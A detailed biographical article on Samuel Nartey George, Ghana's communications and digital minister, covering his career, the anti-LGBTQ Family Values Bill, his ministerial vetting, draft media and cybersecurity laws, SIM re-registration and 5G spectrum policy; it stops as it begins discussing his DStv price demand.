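# Samuel Nartey George: Member of Parliament for Ningo-Prampram and Ghana's digital minister

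## Education, civil service and work in Parliament

Samuel Nartey George, whom Ghanaians usually call Sam George, is a politician of the National Democratic Congress (NDC), which has governed Ghana since January 2025. He has been the Member of Parliament for Ningo-Prampram, on the coast east of the capital, Accra, since January 2017. Since February 2025 he has also been Minister for Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations, which covers telecommunications and national policy on artificial intelligence. Abroad, he is known mostly for a bill he brought to Parliament in 2021 that would send people to prison for identifying as gay or for promoting LGBTQ activities. Parliament has voted for versions of the bill twice, but it is still not law.

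The NDC and the New Patriotic Party (NPP) dominate Ghanaian politics and have alternated in power since multiparty elections returned in 1992. The NPP governed from 2017 to January 2025 under President Nana Akufo-Addo, so George spent his first eight years in Parliament in opposition. John Dramani Mahama of the NDC, who was president before Akufo-Addo, now holds the office again.

Each of Parliament's 276 members represents one constituency, where the candidate with the most votes wins the seat. Select committees, small groups drawn from both sides of the House, do much of the detailed work, and the senior opposition member on each is called the ranking member. Ghanaians call the opposition bloc the Minority. The constitution requires the president to choose most ministers from Parliament. A member who becomes a minister keeps his seat and his vote, and can speak on bills outside his ministry's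 work, as George did in December 2026.

### Degrees and government jobs

George was born on 22 January 1985 and took his first degree at the Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology (KNUST). KNUST's alumni profile, *Tek. Hon. Samuel Nartey George* (2025), and the Council of Europe's *Samuel Nartey George* both give his subject as agricultural engineering. One conference biography gives electrical engineering, but KNUST's profile is probably more reliable because the university taught him.

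He then moved away from engineering, earning a law degree from the University of London and a master's in conflict, peace and security from the Kofi Annan International Peacekeeping Training Centre. In December 2022 he graduated from the London School of Economics with an MSc in International Strategy and Diplomacy (Sackey, 2022, *Sam George bags MSc in International Strategy and Diplomacy*).

According to Adom Online's *Sam George bags Master's Degree from UK's University of Law*, George enrolled for a second law degree, a Master of Laws in Professional Legal Practice, in 2023, took 2024 off to campaign, and finished in 2025. The course prepares candidates for the Solicitors Qualifying Examination, a key requirement for legal practice in the United Kingdom. Citi Newsroom's *Sam George earns UK Law Master's, qualifies as Solicitor* reported that he had also passed the exam. That report calls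 him a minister, so it dates from 2025 at the earliest. His certificates were challenged in 2025.

Before entering Parliament, George worked only in government. He became an assistant director under the Head of Civil Service in 2010, then moved to the presidency in 2014. He worked there as a communications specialist until 2016 under President Mahama, who made him a minister a decade later.

### The seat, the committees and eight years in opposition

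George's first election, against a member of his own party, may well have been his hardest. Enoch Teye Mensah, usually known as E. T. Mensah, had held Ningo-Prampram for the NDC since the 1996 election. On 21 November 2015 George beat him in the NDC primary, the vote in which the party chooses its candidate. Graphic Online's *Samuel Nartey George, MP for Ningo-Prampram* gives the count as 4,910 to 2,831 and the shares as 53.4 and 38.5 percent. The shares cannot both be right, because if 4,910 votes were 53.4 percent, 2,831 would be about 31 percent. The raw counts seem more reliable. Some online biographies wrongly describe Mensah as an NPP candidate and the primary as the general election.

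George first won his seat in Parliament in the December 2016 general election. The figures reported for his 2020 victory, 23,860 votes (63 percent) against 13,588 for Sylvester Tetteh of the NPP, almost certainly belong to 2016, because Tetteh stood in a different constituency in 2020. George won again in 2020, but the margin is uncertain. In May 2023 he defeated another challenger for the NDC nomination, Michael Kwettey Nettey, with 1,036 votes, and in December 2024 he won his third term.

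In Parliament, George sat on the Public Accounts Committee, which examines how ministries and agencies have spent public money. He was also deputy ranking member of the Communications Committee, making him the opposition's number two on telecoms, broadcasting and the internet. According to his Council of Europe profile, he served on the governing board of the National Information Technology Agency, the state body for government computing, and is Secretary-General of the African Parliamentary Network on Internet Governance, which brings together legislators who work on internet policy. These posts partly explain why the president would choose an agricultural engineer with law degrees as digital minister.

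His best-documented quarrel over communications policy in those years was about SIM registration, the linking of each phone number to a verified identity. The NPP government wanted subscribers to register again with the national identity card, the Ghana Card. George announced a "breakthrough" that meant subscribers could also use a voter's card, but the National Communications Authority (NCA), which regulates telecommunications, replied that the Ghana Card remained the only accepted document. He later complained that the exercise was failing people who had complied, claiming that the network had cut off the Speaker of Parliament's SIM even though the Speaker had re-registered it. George would inherit that problem when he took over the ministry. He also petitioned the Communications Ministry to take the journalist Kwaku Sakyi-Addo off the air.

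According to Graphic Online headlines from the period, George called the governor of the Bank of Ghana a coward during a protest at the bank, and dismissed the security chief who came out to receive the protesters' petition as a "watchman". When asked to take that back, he said he owed nobody an apology. He also took the Electoral Commission to court and lost.

### The Family Values Bill

Ghanaian law already punishes sex between men with up to three years in prison, under a colonial-era offence of "unnatural carnal knowledge". The Human Sexual Rights and Family Values Bill goes further, covering how people identify and what others do on their behalf. Under the May 2026 version, according to openDemocracy's *Ghana’s anti-LGBTQ bill passes amid chaos as law’s backers call for recall*, anyone who identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender or queer could go to prison for up to three years,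 and there would be a "duty to report" prohibited acts to the police.

Promotion carries the heavier sentences, but reports differ on their length. France 24's *Ghana parliament approves 'anti-LGBTQ' law, awaiting president's signature* (2026) gives three to five years for promoting, sponsoring or intentionally supporting LGBTQ activities. The Independent's *Ghana's parliament passes a bill criminalizing the promotion of LGBTQ activities* (2026) gives up to ten. The two may be describing different clauses. The text also contained mistakes in its penalties, as the leader of the NDC's members later admitted, which adds to the confusion.

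George led the cross-party group that introduced the anti-LGBTQ+ bill in June 2021, with seven other members as sponsors, according to MyJoyOnline. It was a private member's bill, meaning it came from members of Parliament rather than the government. In February 2024, the House rejected amendments that would have replaced jail with non-custodial penalties, and others that would have made counselling mandatory, according to JURIST's *Ghana Parliament inches closer to passing anti-LGBTQ+ bill* (2024). The House passed the bill unanimously on 28 February.

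Akufo-Addo never signed the bill. He said he would wait for the Supreme Court to decide a case about it, according to GhanaWeb's *Ghana's Parliament passes anti-LGBTQ bill again* (2026). His Finance Ministry had also issued a stark warning about the bill, though George had argued since at least 2022 that any economic damage would be negligible. The bill expired at the end of the parliamentary term because, as DW explains, bills in Ghana lapse if the president has not signed them by then, and the next Parliament has to pass them again.

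By then the campaign had made George known well beyond Ghana as a combative figure. In May 2021 the Ghanaian press reported that he had threatened to beat the Australian High Commissioner, Gregory Andrews, over Andrews's support for LGBTQ people. The Ghanaian journalist Manasseh Azure Awuni called the remarks disgraceful and told him to apologise. That October George defended the bill on CNN when the Kenyan journalist Larry Madowo questioned him about it. In 2023 he said the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, was unfit to lecture Ghanaians on human rights, and in March 2024 he told a US State Department spokesman to worry about American children killed by guns.

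These replies share the argument that governments with failings of their own have no business instructing Ghana. That has some merit as a complaint about diplomacy, but it does not settle whether the bill is fair to the Ghanaians it would imprison. Opponents had also brought the bill before Ghana's own Supreme Court.

Supporters brought a new version of the bill to the next Parliament. It had its first reading on 17 February 2026, according to the Human Rights Foundation's statement *Africa (Ghana)* (2026). George was a minister by then, and a member of the opposing party had taken the lead. The Ghanaian Chronicle's *Anti-LGBTQ Bill Leaves Room For Advocacy* (2026) names John Ntim Fordjour, the NPP member for Assin South, as leading sponsor.

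The new text kept the core of the old one and added exemptions. According to JURIST's *Ghana parliament approves bill criminalizing promotion of LGBTQ activity* (2026), lawyers could represent LGBTQ clients, health workers could offer care or psychological support, and journalists could report. Fordjour objected to his own bill in this form, saying the exemptions would let some people and institutions advocate for LGBTQ rights without punishment.

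Parliament passed the bill anyway on Friday 29 May 2026. Health Policy Watch's *Ghana’s Parliament Passes Extreme Anti-LGBTQ Bill to Coincide with Conservatives’ Conference* reported that only 32 of the 276 members were present. Ghana's constitution requires at least half of all members to be present for a vote. The Majority Chief Whip, Rockson-Nelson Dafeamekpor, has maintained that the House met every requirement on quorum and voting, which is hard to reconcile with that count. The Speaker, Alban Bagbin, who had long pushed for the law, was away that day and said its passage surprised him.

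On 2 June Bagbin told members to reconsider the bill, mostly on procedural grounds, according to allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026) of 3 June. The House's standing orders require at least one sitting day between the adoption of amendments and the third reading, which is the final vote, and let a member ask for a second consideration of any part of the bill before that vote. The House had not fully observed these rules. Worse, some of the amendments it had adopted did not fully appear in the committee's report, which left doubt about exactly what members had passed. Mahama also called for the House to pass the bill again, as JURIST's *Ghana dispatch* (2026) reports.

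The Speaker soon objected to the substance too. Visiting the National Chief Imam at the end of July, he said that he was unhappy with the sentencing provisions, that only three clauses needed work and that the president was "in total agreement". allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026) reported on 31 July that he thought the House might finish within a day, but it did not. On 3 November he promised to publicly name anyone who obstructed a motion to rescind the May vote, according to Ghanamma's *Bagbin vows to name and shame anyone who obstructs the passage* (2026).

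A few days later the Majority Leader, James Agalga, said that a corrected bill would "absolutely" go to Mahama by the end of the month. *Ghana's Anti-LGBTQ+ Bill* (De Barros, 2026) quotes him admitting that the text computed penalty units, the fixed amounts in which Ghanaian statutes express fines, incorrectly, and adding that "not much of substance would change". Parliament missed that deadline too, and at the start of December it was still going through the text in a second consideration stage.

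As a minister, George still backs the bill but no longer leads it. Ghanamma's *Speaker Bagbin Reaffirms Commitment To Enacting Anti-LGBTQ+ Bill Into Law* (2026) reports that Bagbin publicly praised his advocacy in October. George's clearest intervention came in the December debate, where he took the milder side by the chamber's standards. The Minority wanted three to five years in prison for people who engage in same-sex acts. George asked the House to keep the proposed two to three years, with fines of 250 to 750 penalty units, and to punish sponsors and promoters more harshly. He said some of those engaged in the acts "are actually victims themselves" and needed rehabilitation, according to Ghanamma's *Anti-LGBTQ Bill* (2026). He said the bill's real target was promotion, above all by people who set up groups in schools.

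The Minority Leader, Alexander Afenyo-Markin, called this hypocrisy. He said the NDC had attacked the NPP over the bill and campaigned on it, and was now reversing its position. A month earlier, in Ghanamma's *Sign The Same Bill You Shouted For In Opposition* (2026), he had demanded that Mahama sign the 2024 text without amendments. He has a point about the NDC, whose members had insisted on the tough original while in opposition. But his own position is also inconsistent, because his caucus was asking for an amendment to make the sentences longer.

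George's account of the bill's purpose is difficult to reconcile with its contents. If the aim were only to stop promotion, the drafters could have left out the people he describes as victims, whom the bill would imprison for how they identify. The prison term he defended, with a minimum of two years, is also a harsh way to treat someone in need of rehabilitation. He may sincerely want to spare them longer sentences, but he is still arguing about how long they should spend in prison, and in 2024 the House had rejected amendments that might have spared them prison altogether.

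Human-rights bodies object to both halves of the bill. The Human Rights Foundation said it criminalises both the existence of sexual minorities and those who protect their rights. The International Bar Association's Human Rights Institute warned in July of repercussions for lawyers, health workers, journalists, teachers and charities (IBAHRI, 2026). The new exemptions are meant to cover several of those groups, so the institute evidently does not think the exemptions remove the danger. Supporters say the law protects Ghanaian family values and cultural norms. George would add that children need protecting from recruitment, but a law banning groups in schools would be much narrower than this one.

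The bill also faces a constitutional objection over public spending. Article 108 bars Parliament from proceeding on a bill that imposes a charge on public funds unless the president, or someone acting for him, introduces it, and private members introduced this one. The Ghanaian Chronicle's opinion article *Article 108* (2026) lays out the dispute. Critics point to the cost of feeding prisoners on sentences of up to ten years, and to mandatory public education and rehabilitation. Proponents reply that Article 108 covers only direct obligations, such as creating a new agency, and that this bill would rely on existing institutions.

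The question is unresolved and could give Mahama a respectable reason to send the bill back. Under Article 106 he can return it with a memorandum of objections, and Parliament can then pass it again by a two-thirds majority. Little suggests that he wants to return it. He said in February 2025 that he believes there are only two genders and that marriage is between a man and a woman, and his stated objection to the May vote was about procedure. At the start of December 2026 Parliament had still not sent him the bill.

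## Appointment in 2025 and the ministry he runs

President Mahama nominated George as minister on 21 January 2025, the day before George turned 40, according to Graphic Online's *Mahama appoints Sam George as minister of Communication, Digital Technology, and Innovations* (2025). The telecoms companies already knew him from the Communications Committee. In *Samuel Nartey George nominated as Minister of Communication, Digital Technology, and Innovations*, their trade body, the Ghana Chamber of Telecommunications, congratulated him and listed its expectations, including a review of taxes on smartphones and action on the government's debts to the industry.

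Under Article 78 of the constitution, the president can appoint a minister only with Parliament's prior approval, and the nominee must be a member of Parliament or qualified to be elected as one. Parliament's Appointments Committee, which has members from both sides, questions each nominee in public, a process Ghanaians call vetting. The committee then reports to the House, which votes. George qualified, as Afenyo-Markin, the Minority Leader, later said. Afenyo-Markin objected to things George had said and to papers he had not produced.

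### The vetting and the vote

George's hearing on 30 January opened with a dispute over whether enough committee members were present. Samuel Abu Jinapor of the Minority cited Articles 102 and 104 of the constitution, which deal with quorum and voting in Parliament, and wanted the chairman to rule. According to GhanaWeb's *Why Sam George's vetting was momentarily delayed* (2025), Rockson-Nelson Dafeamekpor replied for the NDC that it was too late to raise quorum because George was already the third nominee of the day. That isn't a very good answer, since a committee can lose its quorum halfway through a day, but the hearing went ahead.

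The Minority then asked him more than 100 questions, and Afenyo-Markin played recordings and read out old social media posts. In a 2024 television interview, George had said that Akufo-Addo's government "did not steal from the purse; they stole the purse itself". GhanaWeb's *'I have over 700 scandals proving Akufo-Addo government looted public funds'* (2025) reported that he refused to take it back and said he had over 700 scandals to prove it. After more than an hour of questions about his posts, he complained that the committee was being used to whitewash the former president. The chairman ruled the remark unparliamentary and George had to withdraw it, according to Rainbow Radio's *Don’t use the Vetting Committee to whitewash the image of Akufo-Addo* (2025).

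His most serious accusation was that Akufo-Addo had benefited from galamsey, the Ghanaian word for illegal small-scale mining, mostly of gold. George repeated it at the hearing, and Afenyo-Markin called that "most unfortunate". Even if George could document all 700 scandals, they would not show that the president personally profited from illegal mining.

The other quarrel, about Chief Justice Gertrude Torkornoo, arose from the Family Values Bill. The journalist and lawyer Richard Dela Sky had asked the Supreme Court to stop Akufo-Addo from signing the 2024 bill. George accused Torkornoo of deliberately delaying the case, and in October 2024 he led a demonstration demanding a timetable. At the vetting, MyJoyOnline reported, he said he had made the comments in "good faith" on the information he had at the time. He accepted that procedural rules governed the choice of judges but objected to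 the wait for a hearing. He argued that the case had sped up once she set firm dates, which proved that she could have done so earlier.

Afenyo-Markin pointed out that George was not a party to the case and that the Chief Justice had no chance to answer him. He later said the Minority objected only to George's language about her, not to his holding opinions. George refused to retract or apologise. Mahama removed Torkornoo as Chief Justice in September 2025, after a committee found that she had misused public funds, including on travel for her husband and daughter, according to JURIST. That finding has no bearing on George's claim that she delayed the case.

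The Minority's Afenyo-Markin also told the House that George had failed to provide documents on his wife's business and on a second source of income he had mentioned at the hearing. The NDC's Kwame Governs Agbodza replied that "Sam George is not the owner of his wife" and that a husband needs his wife's permission to disclose details of her business, according to MyJoyOnline (2025).

George replied that he had handed in everything the committee had asked for "and more". According to Graphic Online's *Parliament confirms Sam George and four other Ministerial appointees*, he listed certified copies of his certificates from the London School of Economics and the Kofi Annan peacekeeping centre, proof that he had paid his fees, the course prospectus, and evidence of his travel and accommodation, presumably to show that he had attended. The list answers the doubts about his degrees fairly well,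 but nothing on it concerns his wife's business or his other income. On those two points, the public has only his word that he gave the committee what it required.

The House voted on 4 February. The Minority had planned to demand a secret ballot on George but dropped the idea after respected figures in the House appealed to it, according to *Sam George secures Ministerial approval as Minority abstains* (Arthur, 2025). Its 88 members abstained instead. "It is their cross to carry", Afenyo-Markin said of the NDC side. The House approved George by majority decision and the other four nominees that day unanimously: Abdul-Rashid Pelpuo for labour, Ibrahim Murtala Muhammed for environment and science, Kofi Adams for sport and Joseph Bukari Nikpe for transport. With 88 of the 276 seats, the Minority would probably have lost a contested vote, and abstaining still put its objection on record.

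Disorder broke out at the committee on the night of George's hearing, but it was not about him. Afenyo-Markin said in the official record of Parliament of Ghana (2025) that the two sides had agreed on how many nominees to vet that day, and that at around 10 p.m. the Majority wanted to vet more. The Minority protested and, he admitted, "the situation got out of hand". The Speaker suspended several members and lifted the suspensions on 4 February.

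George complained afterwards that some members had treated the committee as "a platform to exact vengeance" and that he had expected more questions about the sector, MyJoyOnline reported. He has a point, since the committee spent over an hour on old posts about a former president, which left less time to test his promises about SIM cards and 5G. But he also mentioned a second income without bringing the papers for it, and he should have expected questions about that.

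### What the ministry controls

The Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations exists under an executive instrument that Mahama signed on 9 January 2025, two days after he took office. The Civil Service Act of 1993 lets the president set up ministries this way, and Mahama used it to cut their number from 30 to 23, according to MyJoyOnline. The ministry's website still cites an outdated 2003 instrument as its legal basis.

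The new ministry replaced the Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation, but changed less than its name suggests. The World Economic Forum's *Ministry of Communications, Digital Technology and Innovation of Ghana* describes the old ministry's goal as turning Ghana into a knowledge-based society and a smart economy through information and communications technology. The new ministry has the same goal, in almost the same words.

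The list of functions did grow, from four to eight. The older list, on the website, covers making ICT policy, overseeing the sector, writing regulations to protect consumers and competition, and building skills. The ministry's *Programme Based Budget Estimates for 2025* (2025) has the longer list, whose newer functions include digital literacy, cybersecurity, support for start-ups and the roll-out of technologies such as 5G and artificial intelligence. But the ministry's budget fell to about 839 million cedis in 2025, roughly a third less than the 1.24 billion that Parliament had allocated for 2024. Nearly half of the 2025 money was to come from fees and other income raised by the ministry and its agencies.

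The NCA and the other agencies do most of the daily work. The Cyber Security Authority handles cybersecurity, and the Data Protection Commission certifies organisations that hold personal data. The National Information Technology Agency (NITA) looks after government computing. The Ghana Investment Fund for Electronic Communications pays for connections in places that the commercial networks neglect. That work had slowed before George arrived. The budget document lists 1,010 communities connected in 2023 and 472 in 2024, with a target of 534 for 2025. The ministry is also responsible for the post office, the weather service and the registry for Ghana's internet addresses.

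George can't simply tell all these bodies what to do. Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2020, for example, the Cyber Security Authority advises him on whether an institution, such as a bank, runs computer systems that the country could not do without. He decides whether to designate it as an owner of "critical information infrastructure", which brings it under the rules, and the authority then registers its systems. The Act gives the authority the power to license security firms. By the end of 2024 it had licensed 42 firms and accredited 189 individual professionals.

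Some critics doubt that this separation would hold under pressure. Global Voices' *Sam George’s ministry presents a major threat to media freedom* (2025) argued that the NCA had already been implicated in surveillance with Pegasus, a phone-hacking program made by the Israeli company NSO Group, and that a minister with George's views might use similar tools to enforce the anti-LGBTQ bill. The article describes this as a possibility, based on the regulator's past and George's opinions rather than anything he had done as minister. Still, the worry about the regulator is reasonable whoever is minister, and it makes the wording of the ministry's new laws more important.

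### The fifteen bills

George wants to replace or amend most of the law his ministry works under. In October 2025 he said that 15 ICT bills would go to Parliament that year, according to Africa Legal (2025). None of them was introduced, according to the Parliament of Ghana's published list of the 50 bills introduced in 2025. *Gov’t to introduce 15 bills to reform communications sector* (Asare-Donkoh, 2026) reports that in February 2026 George was still describing about 15 new and revised bills as work in progress, and that he called the reform one of the most comprehensive in the sector since 1996.

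*Bills, bills, bills* (Ulzen-Appiah, 2025) lists 14 of the ministry's draft bills, including bills on data protection, data sharing, the weather service and internet addresses. Two others concern telecoms, where the National Communications Authority works under two Acts from 2008. They are a new National Communications Authority Bill and a new Electronic Communications Bill. The Electronic Communications Bill would strengthen the regulator's powers over radio spectrum, licensing and the sharing of infrastructure between networks, according to *Invitation for Comments* (National Communications Authority, 2025). The ministry is also planning laws on artificial intelligence and data residency.

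The NITA Bill also caused a row in 2026. It would turn the agency from a provider of government computing into a regulator that licenses ICT companies, certifies professionals and oversees what technology the government buys. It would also create a tribunal for disputes and penalties for operating without a licence. When a draft circulated and people took it for a law already in force, George told a meeting in Accra on 26 May that this was "so far away from the fact and the truth" and called the document a "zero draft". Arthur (2026) reported in *NITA Bill still at draft stage, not before Cabinet* that the fifth version still lacked the ministry's approval and was not among ten memoranda the ministry was then preparing for Cabinet. The bill still had to clear the ministry, Cabinet, the Attorney-General's Department and then Parliament, which would consider it clause by clause.

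### Misinformation, cybersecurity and free speech

Journalists are most worried about the Misinformation, Disinformation, Hate Speech and Publication of Other Information Bill. George announced a misinformation bill on 9 April 2025 and said it would go to Parliament in the next session, according to IFEX (2025). In July he said it was nearly finished. The ministry opened the text for comment on 21 October and at first allowed ten days (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations opened consultation*, 2025). It later extended the deadline for its drafts to 14 November.

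The most detailed criticism came from the Media Foundation for West Africa, a press-freedom organisation based in Accra. It objected that the draft would punish media outlets and content creators through licences, although Article 162(3) of the constitution forbids controlling the media that way. It also objected to the definition of hate speech, which includes "promoting negative feelings", as much ordinary political argument does. People convicted under the bill could go to prison, and the foundation feared a return of the criminal libel laws that Ghana repealed in 2001.

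Two of the foundation's other objections concern procedure, and they seem the hardest to answer. In cases about elections and public health information, the draft would make the accused prove that a statement was true, whereas normally the prosecution has to prove its case. A division that takes direction from the minister would enforce the rules. The foundation would instead give that job to the National Media Commission, which the constitution makes independent. The cybersecurity law keeps George at some distance from the licensing of firms, but this draft would put a politician much closer to decisions about who has published something false. The foundation also noted that the draft demands far more of people who post than of the companies that own the platforms.

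Mawugbe, who leads Ghana's association of online publishers, writes in *MDHI Bill will stifle free speech; government must re-consider it* (2025) that the draft defines misinformation as publishing false or inaccurate information, regardless of intent. George had described the bill more narrowly in July, as aimed at the deliberate spread of falsehood. The wider definition also fits badly with his own defence at the vetting, where he said he had criticised the Chief Justice in good faith, based on what he knew at the time. Under that definition, good faith would not be much of a defence, and an opposition politician who talked as George did in 2024 would have reason to be nervous.

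The cybersecurity bill would let officers of the Cyber Security Authority arrest people and search and seize property, according to International IDEA's *Critics sound alarm over Ghana’s draft cybersecurity amendments* (2025). It would also create offences of cyberbullying, cyberstalking and spreading false information, with sentences of up to ten years, though the authority would need a court order to see private data and the Attorney-General's approval to prosecute. The Media Foundation objects that the policing powers lack explicit safeguards of their own, and that cyberbullying is defined loosely enough to cover satire and legitimate criticism. George has the power to designate critical infrastructure, and the foundation wants a more open process for this because a minister could use the power to burden a media company or a charity.

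George has responded that the misinformation law "will not clamp down on freedom of expression", but that people have a duty not to misinform (Boakye, 2025, *New law will curb fake news, not free speech*). At a press conference on 3 November 2025, Albert Kwabena Dwumfour, president of the Ghana Journalists Association, accepted that misinformation was an urgent problem but asked for clear safeguards against misuse of the bill (Commey, 2025, *GJA urges safeguards in MDHI Bill to protect journalists’ rights*). Mahama promised that month to address the concerns "transparently and constructively", and said that free expression does not include the freedom to ruin reputations or threaten lives (GhanaWeb, 2025).

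These are promises about how the government means to act. They don't address the burden of proof or who controls the enforcement body, and a later government could use the same clauses without feeling bound by the promises. George has handled the process better. He promised to publish every draft before it goes to Cabinet, according to Modern Ghana's *Minister Samuel Nartey George Pledges Openness in Draft Legislation Amid Public concern*. The Media Foundation praised the ministry for opening the drafts to the public, though it complained that the time for comment was short. Its objections could cite section numbers because the ministry had released the text while there was still time to change it.

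## SIM registration, 5G, television prices and coding courses

Most of the new laws are still drafts, so George's record as minister consists largely of what he has done without them. Much of that work concerns how people register a phone number, get a faster connection, pay for football on television and find a course that might lead to a job.

### SIM registration

George had complained about SIM registration for years in opposition, and at his vetting he promised to repeat the exercise. "There will be no queues because common sense will prevail", he told the committee, MyJoyOnline reported. He argued that the NPP government's registration, which began in 2021, had collected people's details without checking them properly. Many Ghanaians keep money in accounts tied to their phone numbers, and registration helps against fraud only if the name on the register belongs to the person holding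 the phone.

Later, on the television programme PM Express, he called the old SIM registration exercise a "sham" and a "hoax" and said that "no registration was happening" while the government told Ghanaians they were registered. He estimated that the phone companies had probably spent more than 25 million cedis on it. According to MyJoyOnline, he had sent information to the Attorney General and was still gathering more.

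The faults he has described in public don't quite support the word "hoax". MyJoyOnline reported that when he met the phone companies to explain the new exercise, he listed weak biometric enforcement, inconsistent data and cases of registration fraud, which are signs of a registration done badly. Even on PM Express he accepted that officials had taken people's biometrics, and complained that they had not cross-checked them well. His remarks about the duties of a minister of state were plainly aimed at his predecessor, Ursula Owusu-Ekuful, who had defended the exercise in office as a protection against fraud. While the evidence stays with the Attorney General, Owusu-Ekuful has little to respond to and the public cannot tell whether officials were incompetent or deceitful.

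Under the new system, a citizen presents the Ghana Card, and the SIM is meant to become active only if a real-time check matches the person's biometrics to the National Identification Authority's database. Foreign residents, refugees, diplomats and companies use other documents. ISD's *Communication Minister Briefs Parliament on Seamless, Secure SIM Registration Exercise*, from the government's information service, adds that the system will log which agent handled each registration, which should make it easier to trace the people behind fraudulent ones. A foreigner's SIM may lapse after 90 days or when the holder's legal stay ends.

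People will also be able to register their own SIMs on Android phones and iPhones, which is presumably how George hopes to avoid the queues. People with basic phones would probably still need an agent, so keeping the promise depends partly on how many agents there are.

The NCA will hold the central register of SIMs and run a second database, the Central Equipment Identity Register, for phones. Every handset has a unique serial number, and a network can refuse to serve a phone whose serial number is on a shared blocklist. At present, a thief can keep using a stolen phone by putting in a new SIM. With the shared register, all the networks could block the phone, according to the Ghana Chamber of Telecommunications' *Minister meets Telecoms Chamber, MNOs, NCA over fresh SIM registration*.

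George's system accepts only the Ghana Card from citizens, so he has adopted the NPP rule he disputed in opposition. It also gives the regulator, which critics already associate with surveillance, a single record of who owns every number in the country. George says the ministry is working with the Data Protection Commission, which is sensible, but the commission is one of the ministry's own agencies.

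George says neither taxpayers nor subscribers will pay for the registration. According to Osei (2026), in *Sam George*, he explained that the ministry had "engaged" the phone companies and told them why they should bear the cost. The Public Procurement Authority had asked the ministry to appear before it, partly because the ministry had said the project would cost the government nothing. George said that the contract would be competitive. The companies supported the aim but raised operational concerns. They have some reason to be wary, since George says they already paid for one failed exercise. He has promised that they will not pass on the cost, but that would be hard to enforce because a company can recover the money through its general prices.

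Cabinet has approved the SIM re-registration, and the ministry has been preparing regulations for it. In June 2026 George expected it to begin by the end of the year, according to *SIM reregistration exercise to begin by end of 2026* (2026). In early December, almost two years after he made the promise, there was no clear sign that it had started.

### 5G and the end of a monopoly

The previous government had chosen an unusual way to bring 5G to Ghana. It gave one firm, Next-Gen InfraCo, the exclusive right to build a shared 5G network and rent capacity on it to the phone companies, instead of selling radio spectrum to each of them. A country using this model pays for one set of equipment instead of three, but everyone has to wait if the builder is slow.

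Next-Gen InfraCo held a 5G launch on 1 November 2024, weeks before the election. On 1 August 2025 George said, "We have no 5G service in the country", and called the launch a smokescreen. He said there had been no 5G network even in the hall where it took place. He gave the company until the end of 2025 to begin full commercial service or lose its exclusivity. He also refused it an internet service provider's licence and told it to concentrate on connecting the phone companies.

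George was right that there was no service, but the company was not solely to blame. He said in the same MyJoyOnline report that he had given the final approval for it to connect to the phone companies only about two weeks earlier. That left it less than six months to meet his deadline.

The deadline passed, and Cabinet approved the removal of the exclusivity clause. Then, on 3 March 2026, Next-Gen InfraCo announced that it had begun commercial operations. The Ghana Chamber of Telecommunications' *Next Gen InfraCo switches on Ghana’s 5G Backbone* reported that the network was live in parts of Accra, Kumasi and Tamale, and that the NCA had inspected it and confirmed that the company met the requirements. The next day the NCA (2026) gave notice that it meant to end the company's exclusivity in order to promote competition and speed up the roll-out.

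George called Next-Gen InfraCo's claim to have 50 sites ready for commercial service "regrettable" and "misleading", according to NorvanReports' *Communications Minister Describes NGIC’s 5G Rollout Claim as Misleading, Cites Licence Default*. The two sides were partly talking about different things, because the company sells to mobile operators and its equipment can be ready before anyone's phone shows a 5G signal. Its chief operating officer, Nenyi George Andah, was still urging the operators to complete the paperwork and connect, Class FM's *MNOs urged to secure NCA approval, connect to NGIC* reported. If the NCA did clear the network, "misleading" seems harsh, though George's description was more useful to subscribers.

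The stronger argument against the monopoly was that the company had built so little. The NCA ended the exclusivity on 15 July 2026, using its power to amend a licence in the public interest. By then the company had built 49 of a planned 4,400 sites, according to tech.africa's *Ghana strips NGIC of its 5G wholesale monopoly*. *Ghana Opens 5G Licensing to Competitive Bidding* (2026) gives a lower target of 1,200 sites by 2027, of which the company had built about 4 percent. The same article says that the government revoked the whole concession, which appears to be a mistake. The NCA removed one condition from the licence, and George had told the industry that the wholesale model would continue alongside the phone companies' own networks.

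The NCA invited applications for spectrum the next day. It set a minimum value of $230 million for the licences and limited how much spectrum any one company could take in two of the three bands, according to Telecompaper's *Ghana invites applications for 5G spectrum licences*. The NCA announced that four companies had applied by the August deadline and three had qualified: MTN Ghana, Telecel Ghana and a smaller firm, Goal Telecommunications.

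There was little competition for the spectrum. MTN was the only qualified applicant for the 700 MHz band, whose signals travel far and suit rural areas, and it took two of the three lots. The companies sought only four of the five lots in the 2.3 GHz band. Only in the 3 GHz band, which can carry far more data, did demand exceed supply. MTN and Telecel together sought four lots there and the NCA had three, according to Graphic Online's *NCA assigns 5G spectrum to MTN Ghana for US$109.9 million*. MTN won all three. Telecel won three lots at 2.3 GHz, which its director of external affairs called an important step towards 5G, in Graphic Online's *Telecel Ghana gets NCA nod for 5G spectrum expansion*.

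MTN's fees for 15 years were $100.9 million for the 700 MHz lots and $101.1 million for the 3 GHz lots, according to Gibson's *MTN Ghana gets 700MHz, 3GHz spectrum* (2026). The $109.9 million in Graphic Online's headline is probably a mistake, since *Government raises $240 million through spectrum sales* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, also gives $100.9 million.

George told Parliament on 24 November that the government had "democratised" the spectrum and raised $240 million for the taxpayer. The money is a real gain, and more than one company can now build networks. But "democratised" overstates the change, because MTN's two fees make up about 84 percent of the total and it holds all the spectrum offered in the only band that companies competed for.

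In the same speech he said that Mahama would launch 5G before the end of 2026 and that people would see the signal at the start of 2027. He mocked the NPP because two years after its 5G launch "we are yet to see one 5G signal in this country", according to *Govt to launch 5G before end of 2026* (2026). He had been the minister for 21 of those 24 months. If that schedule holds, George too will have held a launch before there was a service, which is what he criticised the NPP for.

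Ghanaian consumers still had no 5G in late November 2026. The authorities had been aiming for 70 percent coverage by March 2027, according to Extensia's *Ghana Launches Shared 5G Network as Government Shifts to Hybrid Model* (2026), a target that looks hard to reach in the few months left. The phone companies had warned George that 5G requires heavy investment in equipment on top of the price of spectrum, and MTN was still completing its payment formalities in October.

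### The price of DStv

In 2025 George demanded that MultiChoice, the South African company behind the satellite service DStv, cut its subscription prices in Ghana by 30 percent. He argued that Ghanaians paid far more than viewers in some other African countries for much the same channels, and that the company could no longer justify its prices because the cedi had strengthened. He gave MultiChoice until 7 August to make the cut or have its licence suspended.

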